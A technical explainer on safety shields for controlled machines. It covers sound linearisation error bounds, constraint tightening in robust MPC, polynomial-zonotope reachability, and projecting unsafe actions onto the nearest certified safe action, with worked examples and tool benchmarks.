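These actions form a triangle in one corner of the square. The triangle covers 11.0% of the square, although 50.0% of the square is safe. The shield can't use the other sum to certify any action, because that sum's remainder can reach 3.5 and its prediction is never below 12.4.

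The sound test no longer approves any unsafe action. But it also rejects a = 0, b = 0.5, where the prediction of 7.325 is exactly right, because it adds 2, the remainder from the far corner of the square. This is about three times the margin of 0.65 calculated earlier from the exact solution.

The shield certifies less of the square, only 2.5%, if it bounds the remainders of x₁ and x₂ separately. They can reach 1 and 0.5, so the bound for x₁ + 4x₂ becomes 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. No single action produces both extremes, but separate bounds don't capture this.

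Splitting the square recovers much of the loss. The shield linearises again at the centre of each piece and bounds the remainder over that piece alone:

| Division of the input square | Certified as safe |
|---|---|
| No split | 11.0% |
| Two strips, halving the range of a | 26.8% |
| Four quarters, halving both ranges | 38.7% |
| Four strips, dividing the range of a | 39.7% |
| Eight strips, dividing the range of a | 45.5% |
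| Exact solution | 50.0% |

Four strips do slightly better than four quarters because the system is exactly linear in b once a is fixed. Narrowing the range of a therefore shrinks the whole remainder, while narrowing the range of b leaves the a² term unchanged.

With eight strips, projecting an action means solving up to eight small problems and taking the closest result. The number of pieces grows quickly if several actions need splitting; for example, splitting each of six actions into ten pieces gives a million pieces in total.

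### Tighter bounds without splitting

The largest remainder, 2, came from an exact solution, which a shield normally doesn't have. The shield has to bound the remainder using ranges of the second derivatives, and its bound may be larger than 2. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares three sound ways to compute such a bound.

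In the two-input example, the second derivative of x₁ + 4x₂ with respect to a is 0.5(1 + b), which lies between 0 and 1. The mixed derivative is 1.5 + 0.5a, which lies between 1 and 2. The second derivative with respect to b is zero.

The classic method multiplies the ranges for dᵀ, H and d, which gives a remainder between −2.5 and 2.5. This range is too wide, partly because the method multiplies the range of a by itself as if the two factors could have opposite signs, although a² is never negative. Writing out the squares before inserting the ranges raises the lower end to −2.

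Fang and colleagues' own method, the path-based Hessian bound, also narrows the region over which it evaluates the derivatives. It moves from the linearisation point to the action one coordinate at a time. If b changes first, a is still 0 during that move, so the mixed derivative is exactly 1.5. When a then changes, the derivative with respect to a varies between 0 and 1 as before. The resulting bound is −1.5 to 2, which happens to be the exact range here. If a changes first, the bound is −2 to 2.25.

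The shield adds the upper end to its prediction, so it certifies 6.0% of the square with the classic bound, 8.3% with the path that changes a first, and 11.0% with the path that changes b first.

If the region is centred on the linearisation point, the path-based bound is at least as tight as the other two. It evaluates each second derivative over only part of the region, where the derivative's range can't be wider than over the whole region.

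#### Speed and accuracy

Fang and colleagues tested the bounds on a satellite model with 7 state variables and a quadrotor model with 12. The satellite is only mildly nonlinear, and all the methods gave similar results. On the quadrotor, a bound computed once for the entire operating range was loose near a given trajectory, while the classic local bound became very conservative for larger regions. The path-based bound was the tightest throughout.

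The method took 0.36 milliseconds for the satellite and 0.94 milliseconds for the quadrotor on a graphics processor. The classic method was roughly twice as fast in the same software, but took 12 seconds and 227 seconds, respectively, in CORA, an established reachability toolbox.

The new bound is also differentiable, so an optimiser can move the linearisation point to reduce the error. In a test on random starting points, doing so reduced the average width of the error range by 16% for the satellite and 29% for the quadrotor.

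#### Neural network dynamics

Some planners use a neural network as the model of the machine. Tight bounds on a network's second derivatives are hard to compute, so Fang and colleagues use CROWN, a tool for verifying neural networks. For a given box of inputs, CROWN finds one linear function that stays below the network's output and another that stays above it.

Subtracting the planner's linearisation from these two functions gives lower and upper limits on the remainder. Both limits are also linear, so their extreme values lie at corners of the box and are easy to compute. This bound covers the difference between the network and its linearisation, but not the difference between the network and the real machine, which Fang and colleagues leave out of their guarantee.

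### How the bound tightens constraints

A shield or planner can use an error bound by keeping the predicted trajectory further from danger, which engineers call constraint tightening. Suppose the racecar is 1.2 m from a wall and errors could put it up to 10 cm ahead of its predicted position. Its predicted stopping point must then be 10 cm further from the wall, which lowers the speed limit from about 0.47 to 0.42 metres per second.

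Most work on these bounds concerns robust planners, which choose a whole trajectory instead of correcting another controller's action. They surround the planned trajectory with a tube, a sequence of sets that contains the real trajectory for every allowed disturbance. They also design a feedback rule that steers the machine back towards the plan, because otherwise the tube would often grow too quickly.

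Leister and Koeln (2024) show the basic calculation in *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems*. Their model moves in discrete steps, so the algorithm computes the set of states in which each step begins before it bounds that step's error, and they don't need to guess the set. The error still accumulates because each error set depends on all the earlier ones.

In tests on a simulated aircraft fuel system whose heat load could deviate from its forecast by 27.5 kilowatts, a planner without tightening exceeded the temperature limit as early as 400 seconds into a 10,000-second run. With tightening, neither of the two versions plotted had any violations under 100 random disturbances. The error sets were also fairly tight, since a constant extreme heat load pushed the real error almost to their edge. But computing the tightened constraints took much of the total time,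 and the optimisation itself accounted for only 16% to 50%, depending on the version.

#### One bound for everywhere, or one for each trajectory

*Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) uses a single curvature constant for each state variable, valid over the whole operating range. The error bound is this constant times the square of the tube's radius, so the planner can reduce the error by keeping the tube narrow. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) also makes the bound depend on the radius. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) lets the designer compute a global bound in advance.

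A global constant is quick to use but may be hard to find. Leeman and colleagues estimated theirs from 10,000 random samples, which took 444 seconds. Sampling can miss the point of greatest curvature, so the bound is rigorous only if the estimate is high enough. They mention interval arithmetic as an alternative to sampling.

Their satellite example also shows that an error bound can't make up for a badly placed linearisation. When they linearised only once, at the target orientation, and bounded the remaining error, the tubes grew without limit and the planner found no solution.

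Fang and colleagues instead bound the error around each trajectory while the planner is optimising it. Suppose a constraint requires g·x to stay below a limit C. For the planned state z at step k, it becomes

g·z + Σⱼ ( g·Φⱼcⱼ + ‖gΦⱼEⱼ‖₁ ) ≤ C

The sum covers all earlier steps j. The vector cⱼ is the centre of the combined set of disturbances and linearisation errors at step j, and the columns of Eⱼ are the generators of that set. The matrix Φⱼ maps an error at step j to its effect at step k under the feedback rule. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is the largest effect the errors can have in the direction g.

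The centre cⱼ is useful because curvature often pushes the state mainly in one direction. A tilting drone loses height whichever way it tilts. A planner that centres its error ranges on zero must also allow for an equal gain in height, which can't happen.

A similar circularity affects the error bound, which depends on the tube. The tube depends on the feedback rule and the trajectory, and both of these depend on the tightened constraints. The planner therefore updates each in turn until they stop changing. Fang and colleagues prove that if a solution satisfies all the conditions together, its tube contains every state that the real dynamics can reach. The planner may also stop after a fixed number of rounds, but the proof doesn't cover the result if the tube and the error bound don't yet match.

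### When ignoring the error is cheap

Fang and colleagues observe that many planners based on linear models ignore the linearisation error, because existing bounds on it were too slow to compute or too loose for real-time use. Ignoring the error gives up the safety guarantee. How much this matters in practice depends on the system, and their experiments include both extremes.

Including the linearisation error made the satellite's tubes only 4% wider, so a designer who ignored it could probably have compensated with a small safety margin. The tubes were 20% narrower than those of Leeman and colleagues, and 45% narrower than those of a variant that encloses the errors in ellipsoids. All 84 simulated runs stayed inside the tubes, including 64 with disturbances chosen to be as harmful as possible.

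At the other extreme is a neural network model of a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, where including the linearisation error made the tubes 99% larger. All simulated trajectories stayed inside these larger tubes, but some left the tubes computed without the error, so constraints based on those would not have been reliable. Two refinements were important on this task. Allowing error ranges that were not centred on zero avoided a 25% increase in tube size, and penalising linearisation error when choosing the trajectory made the tubes 8% narrower.

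It's difficult to know in advance which kind of system one has, and the 4% figure came from computing the bound. Once a fast bound exists, there is little reason to leave it out on a small system. For the satellite, one round of planning took 15 milliseconds, including less than one for the remainder bound and three for its derivatives.

The remaining experiments test longer horizons and larger systems. A simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to fly through a dense field of obstacles. Fang and colleagues compared their planner with one based on control contraction metrics, a method that certifies a feedback rule for the whole state space at once. Both planners were safe in every run, but the new planner's tubes covered 91% less area, which allowed a more direct route. The tubes also stayed bounded in a plan of 7,500 steps. When Fang and colleagues analysed the same controlled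 quadrotor with immrax, a tool based on interval arithmetic, the enclosure it computed diverged after a few steps.

The largest test had 14 quadrotors, with 168 state variables in total. Simulated springs linked the quadrotors and pulled them towards the centre of the group. They flew among obstacles under 100 adversarial disturbances, and every trajectory stayed inside its tube.

The paper's headline figures of 168 state variables and 67 updates per second come from different systems. The 67 updates per second are for the satellite, where one round of optimisation takes 15 milliseconds, and assume one round per update. For eight linked quadrotors with 96 state variables, a round took 88 milliseconds, just within the 100-millisecond time step. Computing the remainder bound took 48 of those 88 milliseconds, because the number of second derivatives grows rapidly with the number of variables.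 The block-pushing model took 762 milliseconds per round, mostly for planning.

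## Reachable sets that keep the nonlinear terms

A shield that adds an error set to a linear model treats curvature as unknown, although most of it is predictable. The two-input example contains the term 1.5ab, which is as easy to evaluate for any given action as the linear terms. A shield can therefore keep the products and squares in its prediction and bound only the smaller remainder, but this requires sets that can be curved.

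### What a convex enclosure wastes

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear dynamics keep convex sets convex, but nonlinear dynamics generally bend them into nonconvex sets.

In the two-input example, rearranging the exact solution gives x₁ = 4 + u₁x₂ for the state after one second. With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the reachable states fill a shape with three corners, at (2.3, 1.7), (4, 1.7) and (4.3, −0.3). The top edge is straight and the left edge is nearly straight. The right edge bends inwards as far as x₁ = 3.64, and the shape narrows to a single point at (4, 0), just above the bottom corner.

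This shape has an area of 1.04, while the smallest convex set containing it has an area of 1.71. Suppose a small obstacle sits at (3.9, 0.8), in the hollow of the right edge. No action leads there, but every convex enclosure of the shape contains that point because it lies between reachable states.

Althoff (2013) argues in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* that using convex sets cancels the benefit of a nonlinear model, because they only work well for linear maps. The paper therefore introduces both a polynomial approximation of the dynamics and a non-convex set representation, the polynomial zonotope.

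### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

An ordinary zonotope with centre c and generators g₁ to gₚ contains all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ,  with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

For example, the centre (4, 4) and the generators (2, 0) and (1, 2) give a parallelogram with corners at (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6). Further generators add sides, but the figure stays convex and symmetric about its centre.

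A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors:

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ

The exponents E are whole numbers, the hⱼ are further generators, and all the α and β lie between −1 and 1.

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, extend the parallelogram above by adding the generator (2, 2), scaled by α₁³α₂. Because this term reuses the parallelogram's factors, it shifts each point by an amount that depends on where the point already is. The top right corner moves from (7, 6) up to (9, 8), but the top left corner moves from (3, 6) down to (1, 4). The bottom left corner moves to (3, 4) and the bottom right to (3, 0). The top and bottom edges become S-shaped curves, while the other two edges stay straight. Adding a generator (1, 0) with its own factor β₁ then extends the whole figure by one unit to the left and right.

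The α are called dependent factors. Each can appear in several terms, so changing one changes all those terms. The β are independent factors, and each scales a single generator. Mathematically, any β could be renamed as another α. Kochdumper and Althoff separate them because exact operations on the dependent terms take a lot of computation, while operations on the independent terms are fast but often give a set that is slightly too large.

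In a shield, the dependent factors represent the action, which the shield can choose, while the independent factors β represent noise, measurement error and approximation error, which are outside its control. An action is safe only if it satisfies the safety constraints for every value of β.

Any polynomial zonotope can be enclosed in an ordinary zonotope by giving each term its own factor. (A square such as α₁² lies between 0 and 1, so its generator can be halved and the centre shifted to match.) For the exact solution of the two-input example, this produces a zonotope with an area of 5.65, more than five times that of the true set, because the separate factors allow combinations of the terms that no action can produce.

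### Conservative polynomialisation

Althoff's algorithm moves the reachable set forward in short time steps. It resembles conservative linearisation, but it keeps the second-order terms. Write z for the deviation of the state and action from the expansion point. Each line of the dynamics then becomes

xᵢ' ∈ wᵢ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ zⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Dᵢⱼₖ zⱼzₖ + Lᵢ

Here w is the value of the dynamics at the expansion point, C contains the first derivatives, and D contains the second derivatives. The set L encloses the third-order remainder. The method also works with higher-order expansions, but Althoff's experiments only go up to second order.

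For the racecar, the extra terms greatly reduce the error bound. A turn of 0.3 radians per second changes the heading ψ by 0.6 radians in two seconds. The Taylor bound on the error is then 0.18 if the shield replaces cos ψ by 1, and 0.02 if it uses 1 − ½ψ².

Each time step of length r consists of the following operations:

1. Expand the dynamics around the same point as in conservative linearisation.
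2. Guess a set for the error of a purely linear model during the step. Compute the states that this guess allows, and recompute the error over them. If the new error set doesn't fit inside the guess, enlarge the guess and try again. Interval arithmetic bounds the third-order remainder L.
3. Split the quadratic terms into their value at the start of the step and their change during it. Keep the starting value as a polynomial and enclose only the change in a zonotope.
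4. Compute the set at the end of the step.
5. Enclose the states in between.
6. Reduce the number of generators.

The calculation in step 4 is easiest to write when the action is part of the state and the set R contains deviations from the expansion point:

R_next = e^(Ar) R + Γ(w + ½Q) + E

As before, A contains the slopes with respect to the state. Γ gives the effect of a constant push over one step. Q contains the quadratic terms, evaluated over R. The set E covers the third-order remainder and the change in the quadratic terms during the step.

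R and Q contain the same dependent factors, so the algorithm adds them term by term. For example, if α ranges from −1 to 1, adding α to −0.5α gives 0.5α, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Treating the two as unrelated sets would give a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The algorithm treats E as unrelated to R and Q and gives it independent factors.

Althoff notes that E becomes small for short time steps, no matter how large the reachable set is. But with conservative linearisation, the error grows with the size of the set, and shorter steps don't remove it.

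The earlier system x' = xu, with the action written as u = 0.5α, illustrates this. After two seconds, in steps of 0.01 seconds, polynomialisation that keeps every power of α gives

x = 1 + α + 0.498α² + 0.164α³ + …

with an uncertainty of about ±0.014. The exact solution is exp(α), or 1 + α + 0.5α² + 0.167α³ + …, so the algorithm has found almost the right polynomial without solving the equation. With the same steps, conservative linearisation gives 1 + α with an uncertainty of ±0.73. This uncertainty applies to every action, even u = 0, which leaves x at exactly 1.

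#### The time between steps

To cover the time between the start and end of a step, the algorithm takes the set at the start and adds all the movement that can occur during the step. For a car driving at 0.5 metres per second, a step of 0.01 seconds adds at most 5 millimetres. The shield compares these larger sets with the obstacles, but the algorithm computes the next step from the set at a single point in time. The extra width therefore doesn't accumulate directly, although it slightly increases the error bound.

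#### Growth in the number of terms

Multiplying out the quadratic terms of a set with h generators gives up to h² products, so the polynomial soon becomes too long. The 2013 format also reserves a generator for every possible combination of factors up to the chosen degree, which is about 30 million generators for 20 factors and a degree of 10. Kochdumper and Althoff's sparse format stores only the combinations that occur, merges terms with identical exponents, and doesn't need a maximum degree fixed in advance.

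The sparse version also handles curvature more accurately. The 2013 version encloses a polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope before computing the quadratic terms, which discards part of the curvature at each step. The sparse version multiplies out the dependent part exactly.

### How each state stays tied to its action

An accurate reachable set is of limited use to a shield that can't tell which action leads to which state. Kochdumper and colleagues solve this problem by adding the action to the state, with a rate of change of zero:

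x' = f(x, u, w),  u' = 0

Adding the action to the state doesn't change the physics, because the controller holds the action constant anyway. But it makes the range of allowed actions part of the starting set, and the algorithm keeps track of that range's factors. The racecar's five state variables become seven.

In the two-input example, a and b serve as the dependent factors. The rate of change of x₂ contains the product

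u₁u₂ = −0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5ab

so x₂ picks up a term in ab during the first step. From the second step on, the product x₂u₁ in the other equation multiplies this term by a again, which produces a²b. The algorithm can therefore reach third-order terms even though it expands the dynamics only to second order.

After one second, the computed set is

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34a + 0.25b − 0.49ab + 0.25a² + 0.25a²b + 0.1β
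x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5ab

The exact solution has the same terms, with 0.35 in place of 0.34 and −0.5 in place of −0.49. The noise in this example can move x₁ by at most 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.1β covers approximation error. Even so, the uncertainty in x₁ + 4x₂ is only 0.1, whereas the sound linear model included a remainder of up to 2.

#### Dependency preservation

This only works if every operation in the algorithm preserves the connection between a starting point and its result. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) calls this property dependency preservation. An operation has this property if fixing the factors and then applying the operation never gives a point outside the set obtained by applying the operation first and then fixing the factors.

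They illustrate it with the interval from −1 to 3. The number 2 is a mixture of the end points, a quarter of −1 plus three quarters of 3. If every number is doubled, the end points become −2 and 6, and the same mixture correctly gives 4. But if every number x is replaced by 2x², the results run from 0 to 18, and the same mixture of 0 and 18 gives 13.5 instead of the correct 8.

Written with a factor α, the interval becomes 1 + 2α, and the number 2 corresponds to α = 0.5. Then 2(1 + 2α)² = 2 + 8α + 8α², which equals 8 at α = 0.5.

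The paper compares ten set representations. Only zonotopes, Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes preserve dependencies in all four operations compared, including the quadratic one. Ordinary zonotopes are still a poor choice for strongly nonlinear systems because they turn the curvature into uncertainty.

Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff prove that the whole algorithm preserves dependencies. Their proof uses the fact that an error set computed for all starting points also covers the error for each one. Inserting the factors of a particular starting point into the final polynomial therefore gives a set that contains every state reachable from that point. The result also holds for the sets that cover the time between steps.

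A reachable set can be a valid enclosure and still lose the connection between an action and its possible outcomes. Althoff's original method for reducing the number of generators removes some independent generators and stretches dependent ones to compensate. For example, it could replace α + 0.1β with 1.1α, which covers the same interval from −1.1 to 1.1. But at α = 0, the original expression allows values from −0.1 to 0.1, while 1.1α is exactly 0. A shield that used the stretched version would therefore omit the uncertainty in this action's outcome. To keep that uncertainty, the shield needs a reduction method that moves the discarded terms into the independent part.

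*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* notes that an algorithm sometimes has to remove dependencies to stay correct. Wind, for example, can change at any moment, so each time step needs a new factor for it. Using the same factor throughout would only cover a wind that never changes.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. Like a polynomial zonotope, it can represent how the final state depends on the starting state and the action. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that any set described by a Taylor model over a box of inputs can also be written as a polynomial zonotope.

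The usual way to compute a Taylor model of the solution over time is Picard iteration, which inserts an approximate solution into the right-hand side of the differential equation and integrates to get a better one. For x' = xu with x(0) = 1, the first guess x = 1 becomes 1 + ut, then 1 + ut + ½u²t², and so on. To make the result rigorous, the algorithm adds an error interval and applies the iteration once more. If the new Taylor model lies inside the old one, the old one encloses the true solution.

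Althoff argues that polynomial zonotopes are easier to simplify than Taylor models because they keep dependent and independent terms separate. In 2013, polynomial zonotopes could also handle disturbances that change arbitrarily over time, which Taylor models could not. Later work extended Taylor models to uncertain inputs, although not every tool supports this. Kochdumper and colleagues say their shield would also work with Taylor models, since it only needs a set representation that preserves dependencies.

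### What the computation costs

For a system with n state variables, Althoff gives a complexity of O(n⁵) if the algorithm doesn't have to split the set and the number of generators per state variable stays fixed. This complexity comes from the quadratic terms, because there are n equations, the number of pairs of generators grows as n², and the work for each pair also grows as n². For large systems, doubling the number of state variables can multiply the work by 32. Kochdumper and Althoff reduce the complexity of computing the quadratic terms to O(n⁴) by storing and reusing intermediate results.

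In practice, bounding the third-order remainder can take most of the computation time. When Althoff tested the method on a strongly nonlinear biological model of ageing with nine state variables, this step took 1,121 of the 1,180 seconds. It used an interval arithmetic toolbox that was slow for this purpose.

The same test shows why the dynamics and the sets both have to be nonlinear:

| Model of the dynamics | Type of set | Sets at the end | Time |
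|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Zonotopes | 98 | 18,316 s |
| Quadratic | Zonotopes | 6 | 4,121 s |
| Quadratic | Polynomial zonotopes | 1 | 1,180 s |

All three versions reached similar accuracy, but those with ordinary zonotopes had to split the set to do so. The linear version made its first split after less than a hundredth of the simulated time. A single variable caused most of the linearisation error, so the sets needed splitting mainly in one direction, which kept the number of pieces down.

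Polynomial zonotopes still leave some conservatism because the algorithm computes one error set for all the starting states and actions together, so the result for each action includes the error of the whole range. In an example from Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, a nonlinear oscillator starts within 0.2 of the point (−1, 1). After one second, the computed set has an independent uncertainty of ±0.27 in the second variable. This is larger than the effect of any dependent term on that variable, and it remains in this set even if the starting point is known exactly. Splitting the starting set can still be worthwhile because a smaller starting set would reduce this uncertainty.

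Machines that switch between modes, such as a walking robot whose foot touches the ground, cause further difficulties. Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025) state in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* that existing sets for such systems either become loose or grow exponentially after the switches. They propose a format that combines polynomial terms with generators for the different modes.

### Current tools

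The developers of reachability tools compare them every year in a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results for nonlinear systems. CORA, the toolbox from Althoff's group, offers both conservative linearisation and polynomialisation. JuliaReach uses Taylor models. Flow*, an older Taylor model tool, competed in 2020 (*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, 2020) but not in 2025 or 2026. In Althoff's 2013 test on a single oscillator, Flow* was about as accurate as polynomial zonotopes but took 46.1 seconds instead of 23.2.

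One of the 2026 benchmarks is the Laub-Loomis model, which describes enzyme activity with seven state variables. The tools compute its reachable set over 20 time units for three sizes of starting box. The table gives the computation time and the final width of the enclosure for the fourth variable:

| Tool | Start within ±0.01 | Start within ±0.05 | Start within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.3 s, width 0.004 | 17 s, width 0.042 | 248 s, width 0.060 |
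| JuliaReach | 1.1 s, width 0.003 | 0.7 s, width 0.019 | 0.9 s, width 0.031 |
| Ariadne | 24 s, width 0.004 | 99 s, width 0.029 | 299 s, width 0.21 |
| DynIbex | 12 s, width 0.01 | 29 s, width 0.40 | 1,820 s, width 2.07 |

CORA used linearisation for the two smaller boxes and needed polynomialisation only for the largest. JuliaReach was faster and more accurate in all three cases.

Another benchmark, a pair of coupled oscillators, is closer to a shield's problem. The strength of the coupling is an unknown constant between 1 and 3, which the model treats as a state variable with a rate of change of zero, just as a shield does with the action. CORA's polynomialisation was not enough by itself. The starting set also had to be split into 13 parts, and the computation took 571 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for JuliaReach. Geretti and colleagues attribute CORA's difficulty to the strong nonlinearity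 that the coupling causes.

In every benchmark that JuliaReach completed in 2026, its polynomials were of order 3 to 9 in time but only of order 1 in the deviations from the starting point. Its speed is therefore not evidence that products of actions can be kept with little computation. If the deviations included the action, a shield's prediction would be linear in the action, and the error interval would contain the curvature. The results do show that order 1 in the deviations can be accurate enough, even for a wide range of an unknown constant.

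A third benchmark is a car that follows a planned path under feedback control. The feedback keeps the car close to its path, so the reachable set stays fairly narrow. CORA verified the benchmark in 152 seconds using only linearisation. JuliaReach needed 32 seconds. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) had recorded 168 seconds for JuliaReach a year earlier. But JuliaReach doesn't support disturbances that change over time, so it treated them as unknown constants. Its result therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that pushes the car left and then right.

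Most of these computations would be far too slow to run between two decisions of a moving car, although the benchmarks also cover longer periods than a shield usually needs. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore compute reachable sets in advance, each for a whole box of possible starting states. While the machine is running, the shield only has to insert the measured state into the polynomial, and the computation required grows as n² instead of n⁵. In one of the tests by Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, finding the largest starting set that satisfied a constraint took 0.13 seconds this way instead of 172 seconds.

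The error grows with the size of the boxes, so they can't be too large, and the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Some variables don't need to be divided, though. A car behaves the same way wherever it is and whichever way it points, so the shield can shift and rotate a single set to match the car's position and heading. Five sets were enough for the racecar, while the quadrotor moving in a vertical plane needed 256.

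## From the reachable set to the forbidden actions

The reachable set describes the future state as a polynomial in the action. The shield of Kochdumper and colleagues turns this polynomial into limits on the action by inserting it into the inequalities that describe each obstacle. At every decision, it does the following:

1. Obtain the reachable sets for all allowed actions, one set for each short time interval up to the planning horizon.
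2. Compare each set with each obstacle and discard the pairs that don't touch.
3. Turn every remaining pair into polynomial inequalities on the action's factors.
4. Let the proposed action pass if it satisfies them. Otherwise, replace it with the closest action that does.

The reachable sets don't depend on which action the controller proposes, so the shield can search through thousands of candidate actions just by evaluating polynomials. Kochdumper and colleagues contrast this with a method that has to recompute the reachable set after every correction.

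### One obstacle at one moment

The obstacles are polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Each side defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and the obstacle is where all its half-spaces overlap. In the two-input example, the unsafe set is the overlap of 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. The computed reachable set after one second was

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34a + 0.25b − 0.49ab + 0.25a² + 0.25a²b + 0.1β
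x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5ab

Inserting these expressions into the second half-space gives

x₁ + 4x₂ = 8.2 + 2.34a − 1.75b + 1.51ab + 0.25a² + 0.25a²b + 0.1β

The worst value of β adds 0.1. The state therefore stays out of this half-space if

2.34a − 1.75b + 1.51ab + 0.25a² + 0.25a²b ≤ −0.3

The same steps for the first half-space, where the uncertainty adds 4 × 0.1, give

1.86a + 0.5b − 1.46ab + a² + a²b ≤ −1.2

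An action needs to satisfy only one of these inequalities, because a state outside either half-space is outside the obstacle. Together the inequalities certify about 46% of the input square, compared with 11.0% for the sound linear test. The true share of safe actions is 50.0%.

For a general obstacle, write the half-spaces as nₗ·x ≥ dₗ, with l running from 1 to the number of sides. Write the reachable set as

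x = c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ

where α is the list of action factors and each mᵢ is a product of powers of them. The inequality for side l is then

Σᵢ (nₗ·gᵢ) mᵢ(α) < dₗ − nₗ·c − Σⱼ |nₗ·hⱼ|

The last sum is the most that the independent factors can move the state towards the obstacle. Subtracting it has the same effect as pushing that side of the obstacle outward. (Kochdumper and colleagues write ≤ instead of <, which allows a trajectory to touch the boundary.)

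### Why the inequalities guarantee safety

The method's central theorem states that if α satisfies the inequality for at least one side, no disturbance can bring the system into the obstacle at that time. The proof has three steps.

Choosing an action fixes α. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff proved that the algorithm preserves dependencies, so inserting this α into the polynomial zonotope gives a set that contains the true state under that action for every allowed disturbance. Only the values of β remain unknown.

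If the inequality holds for side l, then nₗ·x is below dₗ for every point x of the remaining set, including the true state, because the sum Σⱼ |nₗ·hⱼ| accounts for the worst combination of the β values.

Any point inside the obstacle satisfies nₗ·x ≥ dₗ for every side. The true state fails this for side l, so it is outside the obstacle.

An action that fails every inequality may still be safe, so the converse of the theorem doesn't hold. This can happen because the enclosure is larger than the true reachable set, or because the same side of the obstacle must separate it from the state for every value of β. Suppose an obstacle fills the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, and the uncertainty can shift the state anywhere along the diagonal from (−0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.1). An action with the nominal end state (−0.05, −0.05) can't cause a collision, since any shift that makes x₁ positive pushes x₂ further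 below zero. But the shield moves both sides of the obstacle out by 0.1 and rejects the action because its nominal end state is inside the enlarged obstacle.

Kochdumper and colleagues note that an exact calculation of the enlarged obstacle would remove this loss.

### All obstacles and all times

A plan is safe only if it clears every obstacle during every time interval. The theorem also applies to the reachable sets that cover whole intervals, since movement within an interval becomes part of the uncertainty. The shield therefore collects one group of inequalities for each obstacle and each interval whose reachable set touches it. An action must satisfy at least one inequality in every group, so the allowed region is an intersection of unions.

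To find the pairs that touch, the shield encloses the reachable set in an ordinary zonotope and checks for an overlap with the obstacle. If the result is unclear, it splits the set along its longest generator and repeats the check for each piece.

The shield can also handle moving obstacles, because it can use a different unsafe region for each interval. In their traffic tests, Kochdumper and colleagues predict every position that another car could occupy while following certain traffic rules. The guarantee therefore holds only while the other drivers follow those rules.

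#### Why the allowed region can have holes and gaps

A car heading for a box can avoid it by steering left or right, but the average of those two steering commands would steer the car into the box. The set of safe actions is therefore not convex, even though the box is.

The two-input example has the same property. At a = −0.2, the exact solution gives:

| b | 4x₁ + x₂ (limit 14) | x₁ + 4x₂ (limit 8) | Result |
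|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.46 | 7.74 | safe |
| −0.3 | 14.21 | 8.35 | unsafe |
| −0.7 | 13.87 | 9.17 | safe |

The unsafe actions form a wedge with its tip at about (−0.33, −0.25), and the safe region continues around the tip. If the machine's limits ruled out values of a below −0.2, the tip would be out of range and the safe actions would form two separate regions.

Curvature can also make the allowed set non-convex, even if only one side of one obstacle matters, because a single polynomial inequality can describe a non-convex region.

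### Finding the closest safe action

Let α* be the factors of the proposed action. The shield has to minimise the squared distance ‖α − α*‖² over all α in the allowed region. The "at least one" in each group prevents it from simply giving a solver a list of inequalities. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore add a variable λ for every inequality, which can only be 0 or 1. For each group r, the constraints are

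λᵣ₁ + λᵣ₂ + … = 1
λᵣₗ pᵣₗ(α) ≤ λᵣₗ qᵣₗ for every side l

where pᵣₗ is the polynomial for side l and qᵣₗ is its limit. If λᵣₗ is 1, the inequality applies. If it is 0, both sides of the inequality are zero and it has no effect. The first line forces the solver to choose one side of the obstacle for each group. The published formulation also gives each option its own copy of α, and its general formula has a minus sign in front of the limit, which contradicts the worked example.

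This is a mixed-integer problem because it combines whole-number choices with continuous variables. With 20 intervals that touch a four-sided obstacle, there are 4²⁰ combinations of sides, about a trillion. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying each one, but mixed-integer problems are NP-hard in general, so the worst case can still take very long.

#### The projected action in the example

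Suppose the controller proposes a = 0.3 and b = 0. The true values are 15.46 for 4x₁ + x₂ and 8.93 for x₁ + 4x₂, so the action is unsafe. Because the example has only one group with two options, two separate calculations can replace the solver. The closest action that satisfies the inequality for 4x₁ + x₂ is about (−0.42, −0.46), at a distance of 0.86. For x₁ + 4x₂ it is (0.012, 0.189), at a distance of 0.34, so the shield would choose the second action.

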